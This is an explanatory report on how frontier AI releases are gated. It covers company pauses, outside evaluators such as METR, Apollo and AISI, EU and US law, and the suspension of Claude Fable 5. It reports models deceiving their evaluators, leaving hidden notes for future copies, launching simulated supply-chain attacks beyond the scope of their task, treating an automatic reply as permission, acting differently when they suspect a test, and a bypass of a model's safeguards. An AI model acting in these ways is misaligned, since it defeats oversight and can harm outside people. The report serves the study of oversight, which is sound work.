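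The rule addresses a change in how Anthropic works. After reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Much of the speedup came from AI itself, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

A 14-day wait does little to slow research. If a new model would let researchers work 20% faster than the old one, they would complete 14 days of work during the wait instead of 16.8, and they could make up the difference in less than two and a half days once they switched. If the new model doubled their speed, the wait would set them back by a week. The setback therefore grows as models become more helpful, and so does the temptation to find an exception.

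The wait may be more useful as time for testing. A tester who finds on day 10 that Heron sabotages experiments could warn the company before Heron has done any work on its successor. But because the wait ends on a fixed date, no one has to approve the model or even finish testing it first. The announced rule does not seem to allow an extension, so the tester would have to persuade someone to extend the wait anyway.

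Alignment, security and other safety research is exempt. This makes sense because a new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults. But some research improves both safety and capabilities. If Heron helps to build a grader that catches cheating on coding tasks, the next model will probably cheat less and also write better code. Anthropic decides whether such a project is exempt, and which models advance the frontier.

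The pretraining delay comes earlier in the process. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment methods. Amodei said the company would extend the six weeks if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. A finding could therefore prolong the delay, but Amodei gave no public standard for how secure the weights must be.

| Gate | What has to happen first | What is exempt or continues | Can it last longer? | Who decides that it can open |
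|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run, August | More evidence of alignment; tested safeguards | Smaller runs, evaluations, customer products | Yes, it had no fixed end | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Repairs after break-out tests | Less capable models | Yes, it had no fixed end | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's gate before staff use | A safety review | No stated exemption | Yes, if the review finds the protections insufficient | OpenAI; its advisory group and board committee may look |
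| Anthropic's wait before a model helps build the next | 14 days | Safety, alignment and security research | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Better security and alignment | Existing models and other research | Yes | Anthropic |

### Gates that nobody outside can see

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could tell that the pretraining delay had happened, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day the run begins. It raises the same problem with the 14 days. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but according to Tech Trenches, it does not say that anyone records which jobs used the new model.

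A training run that starts late leaves almost no trace, unlike a missed product launch, which leaves some, such as disappointed customers. Anthropic could quietly abandon the delay if a competitor caught up, or attribute a delay to caution when the cause was an ordinary engineering problem. Nothing suggests that it has done either, and its filing for investors supports its account, but the filing gave no dates that an outsider could check.

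The companies have partly accepted the objection. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to let them in. OpenAI says it intends to involve outside organisations and share more of what it learns. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, though a company interested only in its image would have had good reason not to tell them.

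Amodei also says he believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong. A safety case would help, because the company would have to write down in advance which assumptions its confidence depends on and which results would overturn them.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how OpenAI contains its models could help an attacker, or a model trained on that account, get past the barriers. But a company could make its gates easier to check without publishing such details. Before a pause, it could give an outside evaluator the run's planned start date and the conditions for going ahead. Afterwards, the evaluator could compare these with the computer logs and announce whether the run started late and whether the company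 met its conditions. To check the 14-day rule, the evaluator would need a list of the jobs that used the new model and the purpose of each.

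## Outside evaluators: what they see, when, and with what power

If Anthropic broke its 14-day rule and let a new model work on its successor after three days, an outside evaluator with the right records could tell the public. The evaluator could not make the company wait the other 11 days. An outside evaluator can have four different things, and companies grant them separately:

- access to the model, which may include versions without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, internal documents and staff
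- time to test the model before its release
- freedom to publish the results without the company's permission
- a say in the release decision, so that the company cannot launch over the evaluator's objection

Suppose an outside evaluator has full access to Heron. If she has only a day, she may miss the hospital attack. In three weeks she finds it, but if she needs permission to publish, only the company learns of it. Even if she can publish freely and the hospitals learn of it too, the company can still launch on Monday. No frontier developer appears to have given an outside evaluator the power to stop a launch.

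### How long evaluators get before a launch

Evaluators' time with a model has ranged from a few days to about a month. The table covers METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Access before release | When the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | About three weeks | Launch day |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | About four weeks, with the model's reasoning visible | Launch day |
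| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo | Three days, two of them with the model's reasoning visible | Launch day, in OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | AISI | A version without cyber classifiers | Partly on launch day, more on 28 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | AISI | A version without safeguards | 1 December |

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 and answered a list of its questions about the model. In exchange, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before it was published.

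Apollo had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and this rose to 51% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time available, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI published this conclusion in the system card and released Astra the same day. Apollo had enough time to run one test 10,000 times, but more time might have let it build situations that Astra did not recognise as tests.

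The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access in 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and kept testing its security after release. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws that an attacker could combine to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI couldn't require the repair, but it didn't need to, because the repair was quick and the product stayed on sale. A company has much more reason to resist a finding that would keep a model off the market.

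### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo put the model in invented situations where deceiving the people in charge would help it reach a goal. The model deceived them often, and sometimes kept lying when Apollo asked about it afterwards. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading code, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

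Anthropic had found in its own tests that early versions of the model obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt too readily, and it thought this explained most of what Apollo had seen. It changed the model's training, reported that it had largely fixed the fault, and released a later version on 22 May 2025. The system card, published the same day, quoted Apollo's advice but gave Apollo's results only for the early snapshot, so readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests to judge whether the released version was still deceptive.

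Anthropic would probably not have launched that snapshot even without Apollo's advice, since it had found the fault itself and was still training the model. This is therefore not a clear case of an outside evaluator blocking a release. Apollo's advice may have made the repair more urgent or more thorough, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

The advice was also easy to take because it came while Anthropic could still change the model, and following it did not require giving up the launch. It would be a harder test if an evaluator objected to the final version in the last week before launch, when the company believed the model was safe enough. No such case involving a frontier model seems to be public.

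Without a veto, Apollo also could not decide when its objection was resolved. Anthropic decided that the later version had dealt with the problem. If the objection had stood until Apollo withdrew it, Anthropic would have had to send the new version back for another test. That might have taken a few days, but it would have given the public an outside opinion on the model customers were going to use.

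Giving Apollo a full veto would also have had drawbacks. Its test scenarios were deliberately extreme, and a model that lies in them may behave well in ordinary use. An evaluator who specialises in deception is also poorly placed to weigh that risk against a model's benefits or its other dangers. Apollo's finding deserved a response before launch, but that doesn't mean Apollo should have made the decision.

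### What OpenAI knew about Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other programs depend on. AISI modelled the test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source projects. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident.

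GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as a yes, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

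No real system was at risk, because other AI models simulated the results of everything Astra did. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks in the released product. The main weakness of the test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and it might behave better if it believed the targets were real. Robert Kirk, who leads this work at AISI, answered that the model was unsure and attacked anyway, "including targets it stated were real", as Jackson quotes him.

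AISI published these figures on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, but OpenAI had known about the behaviour earlier. The section on AISI's tests in OpenAI's system card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quoted the same figures by 8 September, the day before OpenAI logged its first change to the card, so OpenAI did not add the section after the criticism.

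The card did not include the comparison with earlier models. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, which may also explain why its later figure was 29.2% rather than 12%. So OpenAI knew at launch that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders in simulations, but may not have known that it did so more often than its predecessor.

OpenAI's launch-day safety overview was more reassuring. It described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and did not mention AISI's findings. The claim had some support, since Astra had never attacked the off-limits targets that OpenAI planted in its own hacking test. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

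Both sets of results could be right. Astra may overstep its limits less often in most work but more often in a very hard hacking task with an apparent way out to the internet. Outside evaluators are useful partly because they think of situations that the company did not test.

On the day AISI published its comparison, OpenAI confirmed that it was dropping GPT-6.1 Astra before launch, partly because its own tests had found the model worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within the limits of a task. AISI had just reported that GPT-6 Astra was itself worse than its predecessor in one such test, but that model had already launched, and its availability did not visibly change. AISI's test was narrower, so OpenAI could reasonably have given it less weight. However, blocking GPT-6 Astra at that point would also have meant withdrawing a product that customers were using.

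### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access, which Amodei wants every AI company to provide. OpenAI said it would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

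This went well beyond METR's earlier work with the company. For a review in 2025, METR relied on written answers, interviews with key employees, and internal documents that Anthropic shared. In March 2026, a METR staff member reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

Anthropic's staff may now talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The staff may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can make METR remove information in a few categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

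UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can publish without Anthropic's permission. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs permission to publish.

thezvi calls the commitment to embedded evaluators excellent but complains that it has not entirely survived contact with reality. In his view, AI companies are letting evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. The exclusion of model architecture fits this complaint. A company may keep such details from many of its own employees too, so the exclusion doesn't by itself break the promise. It would matter if a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder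 for people to follow, because evaluators might then see the effect without being able to examine the cause.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Another weakness in the comparison is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only write a report.

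### What METR found

METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before it began working inside the company. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what its reviewers had seen, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

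METR found the argument for safety too weak, though it did not claim that the risk was high. That finding would be enough to hold back a model if an outsider had to accept the argument before launch. There was no such requirement, and Anthropic had already been selling Opus 4.6 for about three months.

In a longer investigation that followed, METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this project had begun well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is still a useful guide to what deep access can produce.

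This was the source of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in a system card, and that METR's benchmark estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. An evaluator limited to public models therefore could not have seen the whole change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

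The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, but it also means that the public may be least likely to see the most important evidence about a risk.

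Commenting on the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her outside assessment did not settle the matter. McCandlish, who is also the company's responsible scaling officer according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

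### What could replace a veto

An evaluator who cannot stop a launch may still influence it if people trust the evaluator's judgment, but financial ties might weaken that trust. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it model access and computing credits, which it also uses for its own research. An evaluator that depends on this support might soften a report to keep it. METR's record with Anthropic suggests otherwise, since it rejected the company's argument in May and received much deeper access in October. That is only one case, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so falling out with its best-known evaluator would have looked bad.

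Government funding solves the problem of payment but not of access. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary arrangements, and a company can suspend outside testing. Anthropic did so in August 2026, after its models broke into three organisations during cyber evaluations. It had good reason, because cyber evaluators work with reduced safeguards and run their tests many thousands of times. Anthropic has since resumed outside evaluations under stricter security practices. AISI has had a similar incident, when agents in one of its own tests acted against real people and organisations. Even when a suspension is justified, evaluators need the company's permission to resume testing.

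The power to publish comes closest to a veto because it can increase what a company expects to lose by launching. In the earlier invented example, the company counted only a quarter of the harm. It expected to lose 16 units by launching after an alarm and 20 by waiting, so it launched. Suppose it knows that an evaluator will publish the alarm on launch day and that it will lose another 10 units in trust as a result. Its expected loss from launching rises to 26 units, so it waits.

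If the evaluator publishes a month later, when customers have already signed up, the loss of trust might be only 3 units. The total loss from launching is then 19, and the company goes ahead. If the company has promised a date, so that waiting would mean a loss of 80, even a report on launch day does not change its decision. The threat of publication therefore works best when the report is ready by launch day and waiting would not yet hurt the company too much.

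A report published after a launch cannot influence the release decision, but it can still give defenders a reason to act quickly. On 1 December, two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI reported that this model and GPT-6 Astra had each broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many limits of the test, including disabled safeguards and the absence of human defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

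Companies could give evaluators more influence without handing them the decision. They could guarantee a minimum testing period. If an evaluator reports, as Apollo did on Astra, that the evidence doesn't show much either way, the company could treat the test as unfinished. Companies could also give an evaluator who objects the right to test the repaired model before launch. At OpenAI, an unresolved objection could go straight to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release. The evaluator would provide the technical knowledge that the committee's part-time directors lack.

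Each of these would work only as well as the evaluator the company picked. If Apollo or METR objected too often, the company could invite a more lenient group to test its next model. An evaluator's independence wouldn't prevent this, so someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator, or at least approve the choice.

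## What law and governments can require or stop

A government could choose the evaluators itself or take the release decision away from the company. Most law on frontier AI does much less than that. If Heron's chief executive still wants to launch on Monday with the hospital attack unresolved, a law could do any of five things.

| What the law does | What it means for Heron | Example |
|---|---|---|
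| Requires disclosure | The company can launch, but has to publish what it tested and found | California's SB 53 |
| Requires the company to follow its own framework | The company can launch unless its published policy forbids it | SB 53 |
| Requires an audit | An outsider checks whether the company followed its procedures, perhaps after the launch | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 |
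| Forbids release above a level of risk | The company must not launch if the risk is too high | The European code of practice, for companies that sign it |
| Orders a model withdrawn | The company has to stop offering Heron, whatever its leaders think | The European AI Act; American export controls |

A ban on risky releases can be much weaker than it looks if the company judges the risk. A chief executive who isn't worried about the hospital attack can launch Heron and sincerely believe the launch is legal, but an order to withdraw the model applies whatever he thinks.

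### The European code of practice, step by step

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with large-scale cyberattacks. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Independent experts wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out in detail how a company can comply. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, still has to obey the Act. Under the Code's objectives, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

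The Code's safety rules, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a full risk assessment before a company puts a model on the European market. For Heron, the assessment would have four steps:

1. The company identifies the risks, including the risk that Heron helps someone attack a hospital.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
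3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has already written down. These are normally measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also has to include a safety margin.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

A company that signs the Code promises to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, so the promise can take effect long before a launch. If it does not, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the protections and assess the risks again.

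This is a duty not to release, which makes the Code stricter than most company policies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice. But Heron's company would still write the tiers, run the tests and decide whether it had passed.

The main check on that decision is a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, list the conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. If the company had judged the hospital attack acceptable, officials could examine its reasons.

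The AI Office might not see the company's reasons for releasing Heron until Monday, because the report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, but the company must send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding in the meantime. The AI Office could therefore receive the argument for release on launch day and the detailed test results three weeks later. The company doesn't need the AI Office to approve either before the launch.

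The Code also addresses two weaknesses in the companies' own arrangements. It offers an example structure in which one top manager monitors risk and has no responsibility for research or products, whereas the Amazon executive who receives a dangerous finding is also responsible for delivering the model. The Code requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after launch, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This access comes too late to influence the launch, but the limit on delays prevents a company from suppressing a finding.

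### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask the company to add safeguards. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

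The Commission could use these powers against Heron even if the company had judged the hospital attack acceptable. It would probably do so only after the launch, since it may not receive the report until then. It can also first discuss the problem with the company and accept a binding promise to fix it. This could produce a better fix than an immediate order, but Heron would remain on sale during the talks.

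The Commission does not appear to have announced a restriction or withdrawal of any frontier model. We can infer little from a few months without one, because officials may be settling problems privately or may not have found any that justify such a step.

They may also lack the staff to find them. When the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter finished in 2025, they asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody in the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. An official who receives Heron's report has to know enough to notice that a test is weak or that the company has left one out.

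### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires companies to publish their safety policies and follow them. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use those assessments when deciding whether to release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

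The law requires a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. Google would have broken this rule if it had been in force in spring 2025, when the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a model card. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If Heron scored 64 on a test with a limit of 60, its company could still raise the limit to 70, but it would have to publish the change.

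SB 53 doesn't require official approval for a release or set a maximum level of risk, so its force depends on what each company has promised. A company that promises never to release a model with an unresolved attack like Heron's takes on a legal duty that it could almost entirely avoid by promising only to "consider appropriate measures", so the law may encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

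This is why the document a company names as its framework matters. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework for both California and Europe, although some of its more specific promises are in the older Preparedness Framework. A broken promise in the older document might therefore be harder to punish. For Europe, OpenAI has given oversight of these risks to the directors of its Irish subsidiary.

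Penalties also differ greatly between California and Europe. Only California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in about ten minutes. If delaying a model would lose the company $80 million, releasing it would be cheaper even if a $1 million fine were certain. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, so waiting would be cheaper if the chance of that fine were above about 5%. This comparison leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which could cost more than the fine in California.

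The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as through a biological weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to SB 53.

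The final version of New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. These rules would help the state respond if someone used Heron against a hospital, but they wouldn't stop the launch.

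California also considered a ban on dangerous releases but did not enact it. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, offered companies an incentive. In the version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state would have designated private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence if someone sued it for injury or property damage. Heron's company could have launched without a certificate, at greater legal risk. If companies could choose their certifier, however, certification would have had the same weakness as an evaluation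 by an evaluator the company chose.

### An alleged breach

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, just over a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that the company had launched without them.

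OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and the ability to work on its own for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown the latter. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

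No official ruling on the accusation seems to be public. The attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI does not by itself settle whether this launch broke the framework. OpenAI's explanation may be honest, but an unclear promise gives little protection before a launch if the company can explain afterward what it meant. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking companies to clarify ambiguous passages when they publish their frameworks.

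### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the American government forced a company to withdraw a frontier model, a step the state laws do not authorize. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners, who used it for cyber defence.

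That Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, the company disabled both models for everyone.

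An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the department used export controls intended to protect national security. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, or disclose exactly which law it used.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, whereas the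 directive covered every foreigner in the world. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The finding behind the order came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models but also develops its own. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its June statement, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

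Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, an attacker gained almost nothing by using this method on Fable. The company also argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody knows how to build safeguards that resist every attempt to bypass them.

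Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government never published its side. Officials may have known something the company did not. But the comparison with weaker models is the right kind of evidence, and other researchers could check it if they had the prompts.

### What ended it

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. When customers got the model back, the new classifier interrupted their harmless coding work more often than before.

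On 26 June, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was satisfied that it had "appropriate safeguards", according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable the next day.

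Besides the new classifier, the settlement included commitments that Lutnick listed in a letter described in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models". Lutnick publicly described the two weeks of work as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, although American law had not required Anthropic to get approval before it launched Fable.

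This is the clearest case in the public record of a safety finding keeping a frontier model from customers against its developer's wishes. The government acted within days of the launch, while Anthropic's leaders wanted to keep selling Fable.

In other ways, the government's decision was much weaker than a good safety gate. Fable had not failed any published criterion. The order came after the launch, even though Anthropic had already worked with the government for weeks to attack Fable's safeguards. Officials never had to defend their reasons in public. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. That suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss without the government's reasons.

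Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. The order barred a French hospital from using Fable to fix its software, but would have let an American criminal keep using it if Anthropic's identity checks had been good enough to distinguish American users from foreign ones. They weren't, so everyone lost access. Such an order also wouldn't have recovered the model if Anthropic had published its weights.

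Anthropic has since proposed rating methods of bypassing safeguards on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can discover them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. Heron's hospital attack would score high on the first if no other model could produce it, even though it concerns only one kind of target. If companies and governments agreed on such ratings in advance, they would have less to argue about when a government issued an order.

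### American review before release

By June 2026, the American government had been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years under voluntary arrangements. After the suspension, Anthropic also promised to give selected agencies early access to a model and its safeguards when the model materially advances abilities that matter to national security. It will assign technical staff to help the agencies and contribute computing power.

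These promises give the government more time to find a problem before launch. But Anthropic did not say how long officials would have, or promise to wait until they were satisfied. Still, Anthropic has a strong reason to listen to them, because it has seen the government shut down a model on a Friday evening.

OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month. At the government's request, it postponed the full public release and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

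Altman's objection points to a difference between judging a model and choosing who may buy it. Officials who decide that GPT-5.6 is too dangerous for general release can apply the same standard to every company's model, but if they choose which companies get early access, they can give some an advantage over their competitors, even unintentionally. The government could avoid some of this by publishing conditions for access and accepting every organisation that meets them.

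Officials called this restriction a request, so OpenAI could in principle have refused. It is unclear how freely OpenAI agreed, since the Commerce Department had just shown what it could do to a model. An informal request can be quicker and less damaging than an order, but outsiders usually can't see the finding that prompted it, and a company that complies has no order to challenge in court.

### The White House Accord

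On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and a few days later he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

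The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine.

A committee and an auditor could still help with a model like Heron. OpenAI's board committee has already asked for two delays, and similar committees at the other companies could do the same if they had the power to halt a release. An auditor could find that a company had released several models with serious findings open. But the public accounts of the accord do not mention a risk level at which a company must hold back a model, or a veto for the auditor. Heron's company could therefore release the model despite the hospital attack, and an auditor could still confirm that it had followed its procedure perfectly.

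### Proposals for a power to block

The companies themselves have asked for stronger laws. In its statement on Fable, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. The details of these laws matter more than the companies' general support, because a company can support regulation while expecting its own models to pass.

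Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in Congress in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. A company that deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

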